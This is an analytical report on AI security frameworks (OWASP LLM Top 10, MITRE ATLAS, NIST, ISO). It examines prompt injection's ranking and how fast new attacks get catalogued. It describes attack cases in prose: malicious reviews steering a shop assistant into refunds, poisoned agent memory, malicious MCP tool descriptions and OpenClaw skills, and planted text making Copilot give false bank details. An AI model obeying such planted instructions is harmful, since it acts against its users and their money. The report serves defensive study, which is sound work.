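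The choice of sources may also explain part of the gap. A harm database is likely to contain many cases of false answers, while a vulnerability database will have few. Suppose 1% of vulnerability records and 40% of harm records concern misinformation. If OWASP had 5,000 vulnerability records and 1,639 harm records, misinformation would make up 11% of the total. If those two counts were swapped, the share would rise to 30% solely because the mix of sources had changed.

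Practitioners may also have ranked misinformation low because they think of security risks as things an attacker can exploit, and misinformation often happens without an attacker. If so, the disagreement is partly about what belongs on a security list. The shop loses the same money whether the cause is a malicious review or a misread policy, but the fixes differ. Filtering malicious reviews does nothing about a misread policy, while checking each refund against the order and the returns rules would help with both.

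### How did prompt injection stay first?

The weights alone don't explain the final order. The simplest way to combine two rankings is to take a weighted average of the ranks. If prompt injection was first in the vote and 12th in the records, its score would be:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

If Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked second in both, it would score 2.0. Lower scores are better, so it should have placed first. Prompt injection could have stayed ahead only by ranking fourth or higher in the records, but it was outside the top ten. So if "fully agree" means second in both, OWASP can't have used a plain average of ranks.

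The problem is specific to prompt injection, since misinformation would fit that method quite well. If misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second in the records, its weighted average would be 7.25, close to its actual position of seventh.

OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Scores take account of how far ahead an entry is, which ranks don't. In this invented example, each score is out of 100:

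| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 5 | 76.25 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 60 | 80 | 65 |

Here the risk with the higher score ranks first, and prompt injection keeps that place because of its large lead in the vote. With these weights, it stays first only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of the other risk's lead in the records.

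OWASP may instead have grouped the risks into tiers. ReversingLabs reports that the incident data could move an entry by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely. But prompt injection had one of the widest gaps, so this rule should have counted against it. It could have kept first place only if it was still in the top tier after the adjustment, or if OWASP made an exception.

Some accounts suggest that OWASP made an exception for prompt injection. Citadelo says expert opinion kept it at the top, and Invicti says it stayed there mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. ReversingLabs, however, says the balance between vote and data determined every final rank. None of the three gives the formula. If OWASP averaged scores, anyone with the vote totals and incident counts could reproduce the ranking, but if it made an exception, the incident data did not affect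 which risk came first.

### Is the low count a "defense effect"?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates how dangerous prompt injection would be without those defenses.

Low counts of prompt injection don't by themselves show that the defences are working, although Invicti says they do. Several other causes would produce the same counts. It is plausible up to a point that defences keep the counts low, because prompt injection is the best-known attack on language models and companies spend money on stopping it.

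The explanation also conflicts with what experts say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June 2026 that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". To cut recorded injection incidents from, say, 1,200 to 60, defences would have to stop 95% of them. Defences that adaptive attackers can often break are unlikely to do that everywhere.

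OWASP could reply that the defences limit the damage instead of preventing the injection. If the shop's AI assistant obeys a malicious review but a spending cap blocks the refund, there may be nothing to report. This argument is more convincing, and it fits OWASP's advice to assume that the model will be fooled. But many companies have no such limits, so attacks on them should still appear in the records. Excessive Agency came third partly because agents with too many permissions keep causing harm.

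Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks high in the records. For defenses to explain injection's low count, they would have to work much better against injection than against leaks. The same argument could justify any other entry with a low count, so OWASP needs separate evidence that it applies to injection.

Developers have a reliable way to prevent SQL injection in web applications, and had been using it for years by 2021. Yet Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive* (2021) notes that injection fell only from first to third in that year's web list. The comparison with prompt injection is rough, because the web category includes many other weaknesses and OWASP ranked it differently. Still, prompt injection has no defence as reliable, so it would be surprising if defences alone had pushed it out of the top ten within a few years.

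### Other explanations for the low count

A company that loses money to a malicious review has little reason to announce it. It may not know what happened, since the payment system would show a refund from the shop's own assistant, which an employee might blame on a software error. Under-reporting would hide many injections, but also some data leaks and excessive actions. It explains the low rank of injections only if they are harder to notice or more embarrassing to admit than those other incidents.

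Vulnerability databases usually list flaws in widely used products. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, fits this pattern, but the malicious review doesn't because it exploits the way a single shop set up its assistant. There may be no product version to name and no update to install. A general weakness in language models is also harder to record as one flaw than a crash in a piece of AI software. If most of OWASP's records came from vulnerability databases, this could greatly affect which attacks appear in them.

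An attack often fits several entries in a framework. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (NTTデータ先端技術, 2026) quotes a scenario from OWASP's new Prompt Injection entry in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and the user's model then copies out private code or the contents of a database using the user's permissions. The cause is prompt injection, the harm is a data leak, and the model's permissions made the leak possible. A classifier that picks one category might reasonably choose any of the three. If it usually chose by harm, prompt injection would look rare even if it started many of the incidents.

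Random classification errors would probably make a small category like injection look larger. Suppose only 100 of the 6,639 records concern injection. A classifier that finds 70 of them and wrongly adds 2% of the other records would label about 200 as injection. Random errors therefore can't explain why injection looks so small, but consistently labelling incidents by their consequences could.

Some incidents may also fit no category. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy* (2026) describes a separate OWASP report that matches eight incidents to both of OWASP's Top 10 lists. In one incident, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate part of a campaign against Mexican government agencies. Claude was the attackers' tool rather than their target, so the incident doesn't fit naturally into a list of weaknesses in AI applications.

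The records may also show few prompt injection attacks because few occur. Criminals may find stolen passwords or ordinary phishing easier and more profitable, in which case practitioners are giving prompt injection too much weight. Researchers can demonstrate it easily, which makes it memorable, and security companies can sell products against it. Wilson works for one such company, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*. This doesn't show that the vote is wrong, but it is a reason not to assume the vote is right where it differs from the data.

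The choice of databases and the classification method seem likely to explain much of the low count for injection, because either could lower that count much more than the counts for other risks. Defences probably contribute too, but there is no evidence yet that they are the main cause.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is correct |
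|---|---|
| Defense effect | Many attempted injections in companies' logs, with far less harm at well-defended companies than at similar ones with weak defences |
| Under-reporting | Successful injections in private incident files or insurance claims that never became public |
| Limits of vulnerability databases | Injection is common in harm databases but rare in vulnerability databases |
| Classification by harm | People who reread the records find injections filed under other risks |
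| Few real attacks | Few attempts even against poorly defended systems |

More than one of these could be true, so a useful study would estimate how much each contributes. OWASP could start by publishing its counts for each risk, broken down by source, along with the instructions it gave the classifiers.

Two people could also reread a random sample of the records without seeing the original labels. For each record, they would note separately how the attack began, what made it possible and what harm it caused. If they read 300 records and found no injection, the rule of three would put the likely maximum share of injection attacks at about 1%, or 66 of the 6,639 records. If they found injection in 60 of the 300, the original classification would be a major part of the answer. They should also reread some of the 1,075 discarded records, although those may contain too little detail to judge.

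Outsiders can make a rougher check with an open dataset described on PyPI's *genai incidents* page. The dataset combines several databases of AI incidents with the NVD, merges duplicates and lets users search by type of attack, including prompt injection. Comparing the sources would show whether injection is especially rare among vulnerability records. The dataset may not be fully independent of OWASP, since the username on its website, emmanuelgjr, suggests it comes from the creator of OWASP's online crosswalk.

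Testing the defense effect is harder because it requires information about attacks that failed. Companies would have to share how many injections they detected, how many reached the model and how many caused harm. Researchers could also set up decoy assistants with dummy payment accounts and different levels of protection, then count the attempts against each. Decoys would help distinguish strong defenses from attackers' lack of interest, but they might not attract criminals who choose their targets carefully.

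New reporting rules will add only some of the missing attacks to the record. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Constantin notes that the law covers products rather than how a company deploys an agent, so a flaw in a widely sold assistant could lead to a report, but a malicious review that exploits how a shop set up its agent might not.

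## How quickly do new attack techniques enter the frameworks?

Four well-known attacks entered OWASP's Top 10 lists or MITRE ATLAS about one to 19 months after they were first described publicly. NIST took 11 months to add one of the four to its taxonomy. ISO didn't publish its standard on AI attacks until October 2026, almost four years after the oldest of the four became public. The lags differ partly because each body decides what to include in its own way.

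### How an attack becomes an entry

OWASP's volunteers propose risks, vote on them and publish the selected risks as an edition. For the first LLM list, in 2023, they wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. A new attack therefore gets its own entry only if the volunteers choose it over other risks. OWASP can also cover it in a broader entry, as it did in 2026 when it included instructions that persist in an agent's memory under Prompt Injection.

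Outsiders can submit techniques, mitigations and case studies to MITRE for inclusion in ATLAS. MITRE staff edit the submissions they accept and give them identifiers. A case study can lead to a new technique. For example, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, contributed a case study on SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. The traffic could look like ordinary use of an AI service to a company's monitoring tools. This case became the basis for a new technique, AI Service API (AML.T0096).

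NIST publishes a draft, invites public comments and then issues a final version, sometimes within a few months. It released the draft of its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in April 2024, took comments for about five weeks and published the final text in July. AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks, took ten months to go from its March 2023 draft to its first edition.

ISO has the longest procedure. A committee of experts writes several drafts, and national standards bodies then vote on one. The draft passes if it gets two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If the text goes to a final ballot, the committee can make only editorial corrections, so an attack discovered at that stage can't be added until the next edition. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years.

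| Framework | Releases |
|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | August 2023, November 2024 (the 2025 edition), August 2026 |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | December 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025, monthly by May 2026 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | January 2024, March 2025 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 |

### Measuring the lag

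The table below counts calendar months from the first public description of an attack to the first edition or release that covers it. The OWASP column refers to the two Top 10 lists.

| Attack | First described | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 (6 months) | October 2023 (8) | January 2024 (11) | October 2026 at the earliest (44) |
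| Poisoned agent memory | May 2024, uncertain | December 2025 (19) | September 2025 (16) | Probably no separate entry by March 2025 | October 2026 at the earliest (29) |
| Malicious MCP tool descriptions | April 2025 | December 2025 (8) | March 2026 (11) | Too late for the March 2025 edition | October 2026 at the earliest (18) |
| Malicious skills for OpenClaw | January 2026, uncertain | Already within a broad entry from December 2025 | February 2026, uncertain (1) | Too late for the March 2025 edition | October 2026 at the earliest (9) |

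The ISO dates are the earliest possible, because it is uncertain which of the four attacks ISO/IEC 27090 names. The two newest are the least likely to be included, since the committee had to settle the text some time before publication.

Indirect prompt injection is the clearest case. Kai Greshake and colleagues described it in detail in February 2023, and three of the frameworks included it within a year. OWASP was compiling its first LLM list at the time, so it could include the attack without waiting for a new edition.

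Poisoned agent memory is harder to date. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which then affected later conversations. But Greshake and colleagues had already stored a malicious instruction in a model's simulated long-term memory in 2023. Counting from their paper increases the lag from 16 to 31 months for ATLAS and from 19 to 34 months for OWASP. OWASP had also described memory poisoning in a February 2025 guide to threats against agents, ten months before the attack appeared in an OWASP Top 10.

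Invariant Labs described an attack using malicious MCP tool descriptions in April 2025, about a week after NIST published the latest edition in the table. OWASP covered the attack in December under ASI04, its entry on agents' supply chains. MITRE added AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) in March 2026. It gave poisoned descriptions a separate sub-technique only in July, but an earlier wording of AML.T0110 already mentions altered descriptions, so MITRE probably first covered the attack in March.

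MITRE ATLAS had no entry on poisoned tools until February 2026, five months after the security company Koi reported a real attack that used one. Koi's September 2025 report described an MCP server for sending email that secretly copied every message to an attacker. MITRE now cites this case under the sub-technique for poisoned code.

The table's example for 2026 is malicious skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. Criminals used OpenClaw's public registry to distribute skills that stole users' cryptocurrency. MITRE responded with a technique called *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, which names that registry as a place where attackers publish poisoned tools. Vectra AI dates the technique to MITRE's February 2026 release, within weeks of the first reports of the malicious skills.

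OWASP had effectively no lag for the malicious skills because ASI04 already covered any poisoned tool that an agent loads. Broad entries like this can make a framework look fast. The shop would have learned from ASI04 that its assistant's add-ons could be dangerous, but not that criminals were filling a particular registry with malicious ones.

### Why the dates are uncertain

ATLAS gives a creation date for each technique, but that date can be later or earlier than when users could first read about it. MITRE's notes for September 2025 list Triggered, a form of prompt injection, among that release's additions, while the current data file gives its creation date as 4 November. Reverse Shell has a creation date of 11 April 2024, but MITRE lists no update between March and October of that year, so users may have had to wait six months to see it.

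Reorganising a catalogue can also reset its entries' creation dates. In July 2026 MITRE replaced AML.T0104, the technique on publishing poisoned agent tools, with a sub-technique, AML.T0115.002, which has nearly the same content but a creation date of 31 July. Measuring the lag for malicious skills from the July file alone would give six months instead of one.

### How much of the lag comes from waiting for a release?

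For ATLAS, the release schedule accounts for only a small part of the lag. The 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025 were between one and seven months apart and span 52 months. An attack is more likely to become public during a long gap than a short one, so the average wait for the next update is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total:

216 ÷ (2 × 52) ≈ 2.1 months

Some of these updates may have changed only the website, which would make the real wait somewhat longer. Even so, ATLAS took 16 months to include poisoned memory and 11 to include malicious tool descriptions, and most of that time must have passed before MITRE had an entry ready to publish. Monthly releases cut the average wait to about two weeks, which saves only a month and a half.

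The release schedule matters more for OWASP. Its last two LLM editions came out 21 months apart, so an attack that became public at a random time between them would have taken more than ten months on average to appear in the next edition, even if OWASP had decided immediately to include it.

### What four cases cannot show

The four attacks are all famous, and all eventually entered both OWASP's lists and ATLAS, so this sample makes the frameworks look faster than they are. Rowhammer and prompt stealing still have no clear match in ATLAS, so their full lag is still unknown. An average lag that leaves out such attacks will be too low.

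These four cases weren't picked at random, and four would be too few even if they had been. All four were in ATLAS within 16 months, but in a random sample that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with only 47% of attacks being added that quickly. The cases also can't show whether MITRE has become faster. The one-month lag for malicious skills may reflect the attention OpenClaw was getting at the time, and a less famous attack from the same month could still be missing from ATLAS.

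A better study would choose attacks from research papers and security conferences without looking at the frameworks, then record when, if ever, each attack entered each framework. It would also need a rule for deciding whether a broad entry covers a specific attack, because the OWASP lag for malicious skills depends on whether ASI04 counts.

### How ATLAS grew to cover agents

When ATLAS launched in June 2021, it was much smaller and had a different emphasis. It had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021), and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK.

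ATLAS's first large set of entries on agents came from the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source catalogue that Zenity had compiled. In autumn 2025, MITRE adapted 14 of the catalogue's entries for ATLAS, seven as techniques and seven as sub-techniques. Zenity lists all 14. They cover agents' memory, settings and credentials, as well as attackers who find out which tools and data sources an agent has or use its tools to send data out.

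Zenity had worked with MITRE before that. An earlier case study from Zenity Labs, its research team, shows how an outsider could take control of Microsoft 365 Copilot without access to anyone's account. When an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, the attacker's planted text makes it give false ones.

Zenity also helped with five techniques in the first update of 2026. One is AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), in which a web page tricks an agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code. Another is Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101), in which an attacker uses an agent's own tools to delete files.

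| ATLAS release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | Not given | Not given |

The November figures come from Vectra AI, which attributes them to MITRE's changelog. The May figure comes from a third-party copy of MITRE's data file.

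The published increase from 66 to 84 ATLAS techniques in autumn 2025 is probably too large. MITRE numbers new techniques in sequence, and the last one from September was AML.T0086. According to Zenity, AML.T0096 arrived in the first update of 2026, so only nine numbers were available for the November release. The later counts match the numbering, because the 17 numbers from AML.T0096 to AML.T0112 account for the rise from 84 to 101. The September total was therefore probably about 75, which would make that autumn's growth about half the published increase.

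### Secure AI and the OpenClaw investigation

Part of the growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with its member companies. The project added new entries, made it easier for outsiders to submit them, and helped ATLAS move to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter also describe work on threat emulation, in which defenders safely copy an attacker's behaviour. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and MITRE plans to release the code. With that code, the shop could run an attack from ATLAS against its own assistant.

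OpenClaw was an early test of how quickly MITRE could respond. For the investigation, MITRE's staff diagrammed how each attack progressed from one technique to the next. According to the data file, MITRE created AML.T0103, which covers attackers who launch their own agents in a victim's systems, on 28 January 2026 and four more techniques on 30 January. Sundar announced the investigation's report on 9 February.

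Secure AI also produced what Cunningham and Dotter call the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, probably the one on OpenClaw. A report like this can help defenders before MITRE adds any techniques, because many new attacks combine familiar steps. For example, if a malicious skill tells an agent to read a password file and send it to a stranger, ATLAS already has entries for most of the attack. The report can describe how the steps combine and where the attack is easiest to stop.

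However, MITRE can't investigate every incident this way. OpenClaw was unusually popular, and its public registry made the malicious skills easy to find and study. An attack on a bank's private agent might leave no evidence that outsiders could examine.

### Grading the evidence

MITRE can add techniques early partly because it doesn't require a real attack. Since September 2025, each technique in the data file has had a maturity grade:

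| Grade | Evidence that MITRE requires |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in research |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

Users can filter ATLAS by these grades. The shop might start with the Realized techniques, then use the Demonstrated ones to plan for the coming year. Without grades, MITRE would have to either leave out new research or present it as equal to attacks that criminals already use.

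In the July 2026 release, MITRE graded 13 of the 14 entries that Zenity contributed in autumn 2025 as Demonstrated and one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), as Realized. These grades support the view that the entries describe attacks that work, but they also mean that, by MITRE's grading, 13 of them had no known real attack almost a year later.

Some grades are hard to reconcile with MITRE's own descriptions of the techniques. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) has the lowest grade, Feasible, even though MITRE reports that criminals have used deepfakes to impersonate executives and government officials, and cites a reported loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. By MITRE's definition, the grade should be Realized. A company that filtered out everything below Realized would miss this attack.

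The data file also doesn't show when MITRE last reviewed a grade or which evidence it used. A Feasible grade could mean that nobody has used the technique in a real attack, or that somebody has and MITRE hasn't updated the entry. Adding a date and a source to each grade would help users tell the difference.

### What fast updates break

Any change to a catalogue can break the crosswalks that depend on it. The identifier AML.T0104 was in ATLAS for about six months, and any crosswalk that used it now points to a missing entry. MITRE's own catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has a page under the old number.

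An ATLAS entry can also widen without getting a new number, as OWASP's LLM01 did. AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) previously covered attackers who compromise harmless tools that an agent already uses. In July, MITRE widened it to include tools that are malicious when published. Suppose the shop had matched this technique to a weekly check for changes to its approved tools. The match was good in March, but by August the check covered only part of the technique, because it can't catch a tool that was already malicious when the shop approved it.

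Format changes can also break software. The example code in MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, a guide to the older data files, reads a list named "matrices". The 2026 format has a single "matrix" instead, so a program based on that code would fail on the new files.

Slower release schedules don't prevent these problems. MITRE's *Version History* shows that ATT&CK has major releases only every April and October, but the April 2026 release split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. The security vendor SCYTHE explains that the old identifier, TA0005, now refers to Stealth, which covers techniques that hide an attack. A new tactic, Defense Impairment, covers techniques that disable the defender's tools.

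In its July release, ATLAS still linked its Defense Evasion tactic to ATT&CK's TA0005. An analyst investigating an attacker who switched off the shop's logging could follow that link to Stealth, which is the wrong half. MITRE publishes both ATLAS and ATT&CK, but that doesn't guarantee that the links between them stay correct.

ATT&CK handles such changes carefully. MITRE explained the reasons for the split a month in advance, then published guidance on moving to the new tactics and a machine-readable list of changes. It also marks some old techniques as deprecated and can restore them, as it did in October 2026 with a mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11. If ATLAS kept retired numbers such as AML.T0104 with pointers to their replacements, most crosswalks could be repaired automatically.

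Lists that change slowly also cause trouble, because people forget to update the tables they made from them. Vectra AI's guide covers changes to ATLAS up to February 2026, but its crosswalk still uses the numbers from OWASP's 2023 list for data poisoning (LLM03) and supply chain (LLM05). OWASP had replaced that list more than a year earlier. The guide also labels indirect prompt injection AML.T0051.002, which is ATLAS's number for triggered prompt injection.

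### Who writes the new entries?

Fast growth has also made ATLAS dependent on a few contributors. Zenity contributed to at least 12 of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. It contributed to more than half of the 22 techniques numbered AML.T0080 to AML.T0101, which MITRE added in autumn 2025 and the following update.

Zenity benefits commercially from this work. It writes in its article on the 2026 update that buyers increasingly ask whether a vendor matches its detections to ATLAS, and it describes alignment with frameworks as a "procurement signal". A company that helps write the catalogue learns about new techniques before its competitors and can make sure its own product matches.

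This doesn't make the entries wrong. Security companies see many attacks that academics and government researchers don't, and MITRE might have taken much longer to cover agents without Zenity's catalogue. MITRE also edits the entries, and anyone can read them and object. The larger risk is that some attacks are never submitted, because a vendor has good reason to report attacks its product can detect but little reason to report others. Secure AI reduces this problem because its 16 contributors include banks, a hospital company and manufacturers, which are more likely to buy security products than to sell them.

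OWASP and the standards bodies have contributors with commercial interests too, but their procedures limit any single company's influence. One vendor can't outvote hundreds of practitioners or a committee of national standards bodies. Those procedures also slow the addition of new attack techniques.

### Pinning a version

Auditors need a framework to stay the same long enough to check companies against it. When ISO and the IEC replaced the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in 2022, certified companies had three years to move to the new one. During that time, customers could tell from the edition on a certificate which requirements a company had met. A certificate based on a catalogue that changes every month would be hard to interpret, because two companies certified eight weeks apart might have met different requirements.

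How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on how specific it is. ISO/IEC 42001 is older than the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but its requirement to assess an AI system's impact still applies to an assistant with MCP tools. ISO/IEC 27090 describes particular threats, so it will probably go out of date sooner. If it doesn't cover malicious tool descriptions, a company that relies on it alone could overlook them until the next edition.

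In the appendix to its 2026 LLM list, OWASP specifies the version of each of the nine frameworks it maps. A crosswalk that specifies the February 2026 release of ATLAS can keep using AML.T0104, because readers know which release to look it up in. This works only if publishers keep old versions available. MITRE keeps past versions of the ATT&CK website online, and its ATLAS files now have the year and month in their names.

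Pinning keeps a crosswalk accurate about the versions it compares, but it doesn't add new attacks. The shop could name a pinned version in its contracts and audits, and have someone read the list of changes every few months. Between May and July 2026, that person would have found new techniques covering the theft of login cookies and malware that receives commands through a public AI assistant's website. Neither would require an immediate change to the audit. The new sub-techniques for poisoned tools would be more urgent, because the shop's assistant already uses a tool from the courier.
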